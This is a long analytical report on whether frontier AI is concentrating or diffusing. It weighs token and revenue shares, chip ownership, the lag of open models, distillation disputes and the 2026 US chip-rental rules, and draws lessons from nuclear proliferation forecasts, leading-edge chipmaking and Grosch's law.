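Token shares can differ greatly from revenue shares because prices differ. *OpenRouter trends* (2026), a set of April estimates from the small site Codesota, ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first by customer spending, at $25 million a month, but about fourth by volume, at 2.4 trillion tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro processed 5.5 trillion tokens at about $1.50 per million. If both volumes are monthly, the Xiaomi model processed more than twice as many tokens as Claude but brought in about $8 million, a third of Claude's revenue.

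Codesota also estimates that Anthropic's share of tokens had fallen from about 25 percent to 12 percent in a year. Someone who looked only at volume would conclude that customers were abandoning an expensive leader, even though Anthropic's model ranked first by spending. These are rough estimates for one marketplace, and they can't replace audited revenue for the whole industry. Forecasters predicting revenue should specify whether it includes advertising, cloud services and sales through partners, because Google earns money from AI in many ways that Anthropic doesn't.

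Download counts are a poor measure of market share for open-weight models. A company might download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated testing system might download the same files every night. In 2024, Meta said its Llama models had reached nearly 350 million downloads. That figure is too old to describe the current market, and Meta's share can't be calculated from it without equivalent counts for other developers.

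Mozilla surveyed software developers and found that 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Because these percentages overlap, they aren't market shares, and a forecaster can't use them to calculate the HHI. Mozilla also found that open models reached production (use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, so a measure of experimentation, such as downloads, would probably overstate how much businesses rely on open models.

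### Ownership and use of chips

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips. The HHI would be lowest if the other four companies split their 46 percent equally, and it would still be at least 0.115, which is equivalent to no more than about nine equal-sized owners.

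Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, and their share had fallen. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, although Epoch AI doubts that smuggling is large enough to close much of the gap. Chinese models can gain tokens on OpenRouter, as they have been doing, while Chinese companies' share of chip ownership shrinks, because the large American cloud companies offer open-weight models to their customers.

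Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented computing power under the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. Yet according to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used the most computing power of the five leading American developers in December 2025.

| Developer | Computing power used (millions of H100 equivalents) | Share among the five |
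|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 16% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 10% |

The HHI among these five is 0.22, the same as for 4.5 developers with equal shares, so none of them dominates the group. But the calculation leaves out every other developer, and the estimates are uncertain. For example, Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

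Only the same five developers were within eight points of the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index in June 2026. That fits the concentration view well, because the companies with the most computing power also had the best models. But Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within twelve points, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. All Chinese companies together owned the equivalent of about one million H100s, fewer than OpenAI alone used. So these four developers got close with far fewer chips, unless they rented a lot of computing power abroad.

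The layers of the market therefore don't all move the same way.

| Layer | Newest figure | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Five of nine large developers within eight points of the top, June 2026 | Fewer developers at eight points, more at ten |
| Revenue | Claude Opus 4.6 first by spending on OpenRouter, April 2026 | Unclear |
| Tokens processed | Chinese models at 53 percent or more on OpenRouter, November 2026 | Away from American developers, though DeepSeek has a large share |
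| Downloads | No shares available | Unclear |
| Chip ownership | Five companies with 71 percent, end of 2025 | More concentrated |

A forecaster who predicts that "the AI market will become more concentrated" has to choose one of these rows. Averaging the rows would be meaningless, because a fall in DeepSeek's share of tokens doesn't cancel out a rise in Google's share of chips.

### Whether open models constrain closed ones

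Even a large market share for open models wouldn't prove that they limit closed developers' power. Economists would ask whether a closed developer that raised its prices would lose enough customers to make the increase unprofitable.

There is some evidence that customers switch models. Björkegren cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace changed with their relative prices and capabilities. The Decoder reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saved millions.

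The prices are harder to interpret. Two studies that Björkegren cites found that open models cost 70 to 90 percent less than closed models of equal measured ability. If customers regarded the two as interchangeable, the closed developers would have to cut their prices or lose nearly all their sales. They still have many customers, who must either be paying for something the tests don't measure, such as reliability or legal guarantees, or find it difficult or expensive to switch. The Decoder also reports that American developers' prices per token have kept rising, which we wouldn't expect if cheap competitors strongly constrained them. But the models were also improving, so part of the rise may reflect higher quality.

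Open developers can raise prices too. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla, and a DeepSeek model was still the most used on OpenRouter in October. Other hosts can undercut a developer that has published its weights, but they need chips and skilled staff to do it.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) compares yields on long-term US government bonds over the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 AI releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and 2025. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. When the two groups were combined, the effect was close to zero.

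The result suggests that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but it isn't a direct test of competition. Bond yields depend on expected growth, inflation and borrowing, among other things. Yields might rise after an open release because more companies want to borrow to build their own systems, even if closed developers lose no customers. Björkegren also has to assume that developers don't time their releases around other events that affect the bond market.

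Share prices would be more informative about competition, because a serious new rival should reduce the value of the companies it threatens. Björkegren found hints of lower returns for American technology companies after open releases, especially in 2023 and 2024, but considers the results too noisy to support much confidence. He also found no meaningful difference in bond yields between releases of open models near the frontier and releases of those further behind. If competition were the main cause, the stronger models should have had a larger effect.

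A more direct test would compare two similar closed models, one of which has just gained an open rival of about the same ability. If that model's price or sales then fell relative to the other's, the rival would be constraining it. The effect might last only until the closed developer released something better, so the test should also follow the developer's newest model, which could face almost no competition even if last year's model faced a lot.

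### Patterns of entry that would count against each view

If the number of developers rose from five in June 2026 to ten by June 2028, that would be strong evidence against concentration, provided that each had a different owner, had trained its own model, and had stayed within eight points of the top for a year. The evidence would be stronger if several of the newcomers had used far less computing power than the leaders. For a claim about revenue, the equivalent number of firms should rise too, because ten newcomers with 1 percent of revenue each would hardly change the leaders' shares.

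Two years without net entry would count against diffusion. If the number of companies at the frontier stayed at five or fell, and every company that joined had spent about as much as the leaders, then cheaper training and published methods wouldn't have opened the frontier to anyone new. Growth in the number of developers twelve or fifteen points behind wouldn't be evidence for diffusion, since both sides expect competition there.

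Replacement is a harder case. Suppose Alibaba and Moonshot join the group by 2028 while Meta and xAI drop out. The group still has five members, so a forecast of "a few developers" is correct, but a forecast that the present leaders will keep everyone else out is wrong. People who expect concentration often believe both forecasts, and they should record them separately before the next company enters.

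## Checking whether followers depend on the leaders

A developer can join the frontier, or keep an open model six months behind it, by relying on help that others can take away. A short lag shows that followers can catch up under present conditions, but it is weak evidence of whether they could still do so if a leader stopped them from learning from its models or a government cut off their chips.

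Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in *Meek Models*. The follower should trail by ln 10 ÷ ln 14 years, or about ten and a half months. If training on the leader's outputs makes the follower's compute go three times as far, the lag falls by five months, to five and a half. A second follower with three tenths of the leader's compute and no such help would have the same lag. An observer could tell the two apart only after the help stopped, when the first follower's lag would grow back towards ten and a half months and the second's would not change.

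Followers may rely in this way on the leaders' outputs, advanced chips, published methods, and the willingness of a few companies to release weights.

### Distillation

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded, without much confidence, that distillation could make up for part of a tenfold compute disadvantage. With distillation, a follower might need several times less compute to come close to the frontier across a broad range of tasks, but probably not ten times less.

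The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the results depended heavily on the test:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
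| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on the science questions and a hundred times or more on the mathematics. Judging distillation by a mathematics test would therefore greatly overrate it. As a broader comparison, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving.

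Distillation also has limits that more data won't remove. Reasoning models usually need large-scale training by trial and error, and a follower must still organise and pay for that training on its own. Distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use.

The American accusations grew during 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported that in June the company told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated 28.8 million more in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic's count of suspect exchanges had reached nearly 200 million. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reported that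 the US cyber defence agency named six Chinese developers that month and claimed that the practice gave them "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs.

China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Anthropic also calls the method legitimate in itself, but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission.

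Accusations of distillation settle little, as the dispute over Kimi K3 shows. Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, reported that White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot said that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Both statements could be partly true. Claude Fable 5 came out only weeks before K3, so its outputs could have influenced the last stage of K3's training but hardly the earlier months of pre-training. Counting the exchanges used for distillation doesn't show how much they improved a model, and everyone making or denying these claims has a commercial or political interest in them.

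If followers depended on distillation to catch up, they would come close to the models leaders sell to the public but fall further behind the ones leaders keep private. They would seldom take the overall lead. Their progress would also slow soon after leaders improved their defences, and the slowdown would appear first in updates to existing models.

### Access to advanced chips

American rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced Nvidia chips, but for several years the companies appeared free to rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips while data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

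If catch-up depended on those chips, developers that lost access would release large new models later than planned, and developers that already used Chinese chips would suffer less. The clearest test would be a model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, but DeepSeek V4 doesn't provide one. DeepSeek adapted it to run on Huawei chips, but US officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips, and McGuire notes in his CFR commentary that the technical report doesn't identify the chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek admitted that it had too few chips to offer the larger version to most customers, so a chip shortage can limit how widely a company sells a model even after training it.

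Huawei's chips are still far slower than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China could make up some of the difference by using many more chips, if it can manufacture them and keep them working together through a long training run.

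This dependence is specific to Chinese developers, not inherent to open models. Thinking Machines, an American company, recently released a small open-weight model that scored the same as a popular small Qwen model on the Artificial Analysis index. If companies outside China also released competitive large open-weight models, open models could keep pace even if every Chinese developer fell behind.

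### Published methods

Even if leaders stop publishing their methods, they can't easily hide that a method works. In 2021 a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold's 90, and may have needed only half the compute. Similarly, several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

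Cloutier and colleagues think that in every era one company jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. In their view, "Nothing stays secret forever". If followers needed published papers, each new kind of model should have taken longer to copy as the leaders became more secretive. The quick response to o1 counts against followers needing those papers, although distillation may have made up for some of the unpublished detail.

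Copying takes time even when the method is known. Epoch AI points out that a follower that understood a new model perfectly on release day would still need to train its own, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. Leaders also copy from followers, so they would lose something if followers stopped publishing.

### Decisions to release weights

An open model exists only because its developer chose to publish it, and developers often change their minds. Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private and that Alibaba sells some versions of its models only as an online service. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 but required the largest businesses using it to display its name. Some developers have become more open. DeepSeek made its licence more permissive, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models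 after DeepSeek's success with R1. Meta returned to open releases in August 2026.

A forecaster can test how much the lag depends on one company's decision by removing that company's models from the data and recalculating the lag. In April 2026, the lag would not have depended much on any one company. McGuire judged that Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 were about level with DeepSeek V4 on most public benchmarks, so any one of the three developers could have closed its models without opening a large gap. However, all three are Chinese and the same government could restrict them all at once, so a much harder test would be to remove them together.

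If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, people would keep the ones they had already downloaded. A forecast about a fixed level that open models had already reached would still be correct, but a forecast that open models will keep up with the frontier would start to fail at once.

The number of capable developers needn't change either. When Alibaba offered its large Qwen 4 model only as a service, it reduced the supply of open models but remained a competitor. Dependence on a company's willingness to publish would therefore show up as a growing gap between that company's closed and open models, while the gap between its best model and the leaders' would change little.

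### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In a natural experiment, outside events change one condition and researchers observe what follows. Something close to this began in autumn 2026, when two practices that help the followers became harder within about two months. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation, and the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced chips.

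The chip rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. A cluster just below the 758-chip limit could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, but would need more than four and a half years to train Llama 3.1 405B. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for small models and experiments, but would find it very hard to train a large new model on rented chips.

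The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, describes the first effects:

- **Z.ai** had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and the launch may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- **Moonshot** expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027, instead of in January.

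These accounts come from unnamed people, and neither company responded to Reuters. The chip rule can't have caused much of GLM-5.5's first delay, because the model was already late a week after the rule began, and operators that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. One of the sources blamed that delay partly on the defences against distillation.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the defences to slow post-training, and with it the updates between major releases, and the loss of chips to affect the long pre-training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the effects of the defences should appear by early 2027 and those of the chip loss some months later.

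#### The nine-month estimate

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall as much as nine months behind. It starts from Mozilla's range of three to six months and adds the expected effects of the restrictions, but gives no calculation, so the figure is a journalist's forecast. Its size is plausible because, at the growth rate in *Meek Models*, going from six months behind to nine would mean losing about half of a follower's effective compute, and Epoch AI thinks distillation alone could contribute more than that.

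The article's other evidence is weaker than it looks. It gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a score of 47. A few weeks earlier, K3.1 Pro had scored 55, only 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The apparent growth in the gap, from 3 points to 18, has two causes. Artificial Analysis changed its index, as the article acknowledges, which lowered K3.1 Pro's score, and Anthropic released a stronger model. Neither has anything to do with chips or distillation in China.

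#### Other explanations for a longer lag

Some of the change may have started before the restrictions. Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai in April as having already said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Leaders that use their own models to speed up research could also widen their lead even if followers faced no restrictions. Large models also often arrive late for ordinary technical reasons.

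Workarounds could hide followers' dependence on the leaders. Reuters' sources say Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to learn from. The chip rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and the Commerce Department will consider each licence application separately. The rule may also change. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that US agencies disagreed about issuing it, and that the department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules.

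Comparing developers helps with some of these problems. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on its chips. Suppose that by mid-2027 Moonshot's lag has grown by five months and DeepSeek's by two. Faster progress by the leaders and better defences against distillation affect both companies, so they could explain the two months of added lag that both have in common. The other three months would be only a rough estimate of the effect of losing rented chips, because the companies may also differ in how much they distil.

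#### What the data should show by mid-2027

The two forecasters could commit to predictions like these before the licensing deadline in February:

| Measure | If catch-up depends on the leaders' outputs or American chips | If followers can manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Average lag of open models from January to June 2027, by Epoch AI's strict rule (six months in early 2026) | Nine months or more | Seven months or less |
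| Lag in cybersecurity (six to seven months in October 2026) | Ten months or more | Seven months or less |
| Release of Kimi K4 | June or later | By the end of March |
| Best model trained entirely on Chinese chips | More than a year behind the frontier | Within seven months of it |
| Moonshot compared with DeepSeek | Moonshot's lag grows by at least two months more | The difference is smaller |

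The last row tests only for dependence on rented chips. If both companies' lags grew by four months, the defences against distillation or faster progress by the leaders would explain the growth better.

The baseline for the first row is the strict six months, not the four months in Epoch AI's May headline.

The test works only if the restrictions substantially reduce Chinese developers' computing power. If the Commerce Department gives most existing operators a licence in February, a steady lag won't be evidence about whether those developers depend on chips. The forecasters should record their best estimate of how much computing power Chinese developers lost, and agree to cancel the predictions about chips if the loss was small.

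A longer lag in 2027 wouldn't prove that the dependence is permanent. Chan expects the gap to widen at first but thinks a move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable later. McGuire argues that fully closing the loopholes would let the United States open up a lead "measured in years, not months". If the restrictions hold and the lag is still below a year at the end of 2028, his forecast will look badly wrong.

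### Models that public tests don't cover

Lags based on release dates leave out the time that each developer held back a finished model. With that time included, the lag is

true lag = public lag + time the leader waited − time the follower waited

If an open model is released six months after the closed model it matches, but the leader waited four months to release its finished model and the follower waited one, the true lag is nine months. A change in these waiting times can also make followers seem to be catching up. If leaders began to wait four months instead of one, the gap between releases would shrink by three months even if followers were no faster.

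Anthropic's 2026 models show how much this can matter. In July, Kimi K3 came within half a point of Claude Fable 5 on an index of held-out tests, about a month after Fable 5's release. But in April Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, and let only selected organisations use it. Counting from April, K3 was about three months behind. Cloutier and colleagues put the end of Mythos's training at most 114 days before Fable 5's release. Counting from then, K3 could have been as much as five months behind. That is a high estimate, because Moonshot must also have waited some time before releasing K3.

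Access can also end. Fable 5 came under restriction on 12 June, according to eWeek. A simple rule for such cases is to record two dates for every leading model: the first published result from an outside tester and the first day of general sale. The first date is often available because government institutes sometimes test models that the public can't use, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. With both dates, forecasters can measure how far followers lag behind the known frontier and behind the public one.

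Withholding a model may lengthen followers' true lag as well as hide it, because they can't distil from a model they can't use, and they can't copy an ability they have never seen. Meanwhile, the leader can use the model in its own research.

Some models may never appear in either record. Grogan, who otherwise holds the strongest form of the diffusion view, predicts a lasting split between commercial AI and classified AI that governments build on different data and outsiders can't measure. He may be right, but a forecaster can't score a claim about models that no outsider can test. Pointing to a secret military model after a prediction fails would just be another way of redefining the frontier.

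There is also a good argument for ignoring withheld models in many cases. A company that keeps a model to itself has paid to train it but wins no customers with it. Interconnects observes that many people keep paying for the most capable model even as open ones improve. A leader that withholds its best model gives up that income, which it may need for the next training run. Michael Horowitz, writing for CFR, argues that countries gain economic and military power from AI by putting good-enough systems to work quickly and widely. Cheap, open, second-best models can be used this way, and he notes that Chinese models already have more downloads than American ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

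This argument is strong for claims about revenue, adoption or influence over customers, for which the public frontier is the right one to measure. It is much weaker where a model is valuable without being sold. For example, a company can use a private model to speed up its own research, and an intelligence agency can use one to break into computers. The benefits of a private model can also spread more widely than access to it. Only a few selected organisations could use Mythos, but they could repair weaknesses in their own software, which protected people who would never use the model.

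## How similar predictions about earlier technologies turned out

The effects of the autumn 2026 restrictions will take a year or more to appear, but predictions about older technologies can already be checked. In the early 1960s, American officials predicted how many countries would build nuclear weapons and by when. Computer buyers argued for decades about whether large machines would always be better value than small ones. Computer chips became cheap and common, while fewer and fewer companies could make the best ones.

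### Nuclear weapons

In a presidential debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said that "10, 15, or 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). By then, five countries had tested a nuclear weapon: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and, that October, China. Kennedy's lowest figure was twice the true one if "capacity" means having a weapon, but his prediction was fairly accurate if it means being able to build one. In 1963, American intelligence agencies counted eight countries that could do so within ten years, besides the four that already had weapons.

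At a press conference in March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces this forecast to a secret memorandum that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others soon afterwards, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

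| Forecast | Judged at | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, October 1960 | End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 countries | 5 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1970 | 10 countries | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 countries | 7 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | 1973 | Eight named newcomers | Two of the eight |
| Intelligence agencies, June 1963 | 1973 | No widespread proliferation | Two newcomers |

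The number of nuclear states at a given date depends on how Israel and India are counted, but Kennedy's figures are wrong either way. Israel has never announced that it has nuclear weapons, but the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) cites the historian Avner Cohen's finding that it had an operational one by May 1967. This report counts India from its test in May 1974, although India did not turn the device into a weapon until many years later.

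*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states today, including the later arrivals Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa, which built six weapons and then dismantled them, brings the total to ten, the number Kennedy feared there would be by 1970.

#### Being able to build a bomb and wanting one

McNamara's eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973, India and South Africa acquired them later, and the other four never did. His memorandum warned that the list was too long. A table in it rated the motivation of India and Australia as "low" and that of Japan as "very low", but added that India and Japan might change their minds because of China.

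Four months later, the intelligence agencies made a better forecast by separating whether a country could build nuclear weapons from whether it would choose to. CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) estimated that a country with the necessary industry could test its first device for $140 million to $180 million, then make one or two small weapons a year for $20 million to $30 million a year. A programme to make 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600 million to $700 million before the first test. The agencies agreed that cost was becoming "less a barrier", but expected countries' decisions to depend more on political and military aims than on wealth or skill.

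They also estimated how long each of eight capable countries would need.

| Country | Time needed after deciding to build | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Had a weapon by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Never built one |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 years | Tested a device in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Never built one |
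| Japan | 5–6 years | Never built one |
| China | Already building, test possible in 1964 | Tested in October 1964 |

The middle column does not predict the last one well. Canada was closer to a bomb than any other country that had not started a weapons programme, but it never built one. China continued its programme even though the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help and the Chinese economy was in trouble. The agencies judged that only China had begun a programme and that Israel would probably try, and these were the two countries that succeeded within the ten years.

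American intelligence forecasts about which countries would build nuclear weapons were uneven. In 1957, analysts gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb. In October 1964, days after the Chinese test, they thought India would probably decide to develop weapons within a few years, but it took almost ten. That December, a CIA report concluded that Israel had probably decided against building any. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) scored nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966 and found that close to 80 percent of the testable ones were correct, and that accuracy improved sharply in the 1960s.

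A score of 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds. McNamara's table listed 18 countries without nuclear weapons, and only China, India and Israel went on to build them. Someone who knew nothing about these countries and answered "no" for all 18 would have been right about 15, or 83 percent. The comparison is loose, because the study scored judgments about what countries intended, and some countries considered a bomb without building one. Still, the improvement over time is better evidence of skill than the percentage.

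#### How much policy explains

Governments also tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons that pessimists had forecast. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a limited test ban in 1963. After the Chinese test, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a panel to study the problem. The State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* records the panel's view that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding the spread". A treaty against proliferation followed in 1968. Lavoy credits Johnson's priorities with slowing the spread considerably.

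Alternatively, most countries may never have wanted nuclear weapons much. American analysts came close to saying this in 1985, when they wrote that the incentives had been weaker than people once thought and that nearly every change in the previous decade had made a weapon more costly to develop or less useful to have. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, attributes the errors in early predictions partly to treating technology, rather than intent, as the main cause of proliferation.

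The June 1963 estimate is some evidence for this second explanation. The agencies already expected little proliferation when neither the test ban nor the later treaty existed, so those agreements can't be the only reason it stayed limited. But the United States was already protecting its allies, and the agencies warned that West Germany would become more interested in a bomb if it began to doubt that protection. So policy probably held back some countries that could have afforded a weapon, although nobody can say how many.

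Kennedy's forecast of nuclear proliferation is hard to score because it was conditional. He said "unless we are successful", and by 1970 his successors could claim partial success, so a strict judge might cancel the prediction instead of marking it wrong. He could have avoided the problem by giving two numbers, one with a test ban and one without. Likewise, a forecaster who expects falling costs to bring in new AI developers should say how many there will be if governments restrict chips and how many if they don't.

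### Leading-edge chip manufacturing

According to Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a new chip plant doubles about every four years. The law is about cost and has no end date, but people inferred from it that fewer companies would be able to keep competing. The natural test of that inference is to count the companies mass-producing processors with the newest manufacturing process.

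The number of companies able to make the most advanced processors fell from roughly two dozen in the early 2000s to three in 2018, when the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries gave up developing the next process. The three left were TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. The forecast about companies was right, even though the forecast about cost was too high. A leading plant cost roughly $1 billion in the mid-1990s and around $20 billion by the early 2020s, doubling about every six years. Plant costs still grew much faster than the industry's sales, so each new plant needed a larger share of the world's customers to pay for it.

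Meanwhile, computing became so cheap that manufacturers put chips in cars, toys and washing machines. Someone who measured concentration by the price of a calculation or the number of users would have seen only computing spreading.

The chip design business also became easier to enter as manufacturing became harder. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, so a company with a good design no longer needs a plant. AMD, which designs processors, spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries in 2009. When GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips, AMD moved its most advanced products to TSMC. The number of companies able to make such chips fell by one, but AMD went on competing with Intel. However, AMD now depended on a supplier it could not replace, which a count of chip designers would not have shown.

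This is close to Vipra and Korinek's forecast for AI, with a few producers at the frontier and many businesses building on them. The case shows that such a market can last for years and serve billions of people, but AI may not follow the same path. Here the market concentrated because a cost outgrew it, while AI developers' ability to pay has so far been growing too.

### Grosch's law and the large central computer

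In 1953 H. R. J. Grosch proposed that a computer had to be a hundred times faster to cut the cost of each calculation to a tenth, according to The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025). He pointed out that one multiplication on a desk calculator then cost about four cents, while a big machine could do 25 for one cent.

If C is the price of a computer and S is its speed, the relationship is

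C = k × Sᵃ

where k is a constant. Under Grosch's law, a is 0.5, so a machine 100 times as fast costs only ten times as much. Suppose an organisation needs 100 units of computing. It can buy 100 small machines, or one large machine for the price of ten small ones. If a is 1, the two options cost the same and there is no reason to centralise.

Grosch's law described computers on sale at the same time and had no stated time limit. People took it as a forecast that large shared machines would remain the economical choice. They could test it by comparing the prices and speeds of machines launched in the same year and estimating how speed rose with price. Using a single year mattered because computers were getting cheaper anyway. The Shape of Code stresses that a falling cost over time is unrelated to whether large machines are cheaper per calculation. People who cite falling training costs as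 evidence against concentration in AI often confuse the same two things.

Early evidence supported Grosch's law. Kenneth Knight's estimate, based on computers from 1944 to 1967, came close to Grosch's figure. But Knight had assumed that prices fell at the same rate every year, and when The Shape of Code analysed each year separately, the data did not fit the law closely.

By the 1980s there were several kinds of computer to compare. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, grouped them by size and power before asking whether Grosch's law still held. *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* took his analysis further and found a different relationship for each class. The law no longer applied to minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. Then Haim Mendelson, in *Economies of scale in computing*, found no economies of scale. A reader objected in *ACM forum* that Mendelson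 had assumed this result by taking a model without economies of scale as the true one.

Researchers were still refining tests of whether larger computers delivered more computing per dollar when the question lost its importance. *Some new results in testing for economies of scale in computing* (1992) proposed a new method and applied it to machines from 1985 and 1988. By then, according to The Shape of Code, computers built around microprocessors had displaced both mainframes and minicomputers on price and performance. The dictionary entry *Grosch's law* describes the law as approximately true in its day but almost completely invalidated by chips carrying thousands of components.

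The forecast of centralisation failed because a new kind of machine arrived. Even a perfect estimate of a for mainframes would not have revealed this. Similarly, an estimate of how AI improves with compute could be exactly right about today's models and still mislead a forecaster if a cheaper design replaced them. Anyone who relies on such an estimate should say which change in design would make them withdraw their forecast.

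Large systems later regained an advantage, this time because their owners get discounts on bulk purchases and spread fixed costs over many machines. Five companies now own most of the world's AI computing power. A 1970 forecast of centralised computing would have looked wrong in 1995 and much better in 2025.

### Where AI differs

A published model is far easier to copy than any of these technologies. A country that obtained the design of a bomb still needed plutonium, and a company that obtained the plans of a chip plant would still have to build the plant, but a model's weights are the finished product. The nuclear record is a poor guide to whether governments can contain a model after its release. It is more relevant to training new models, which still requires scarce chips that governments can restrict.

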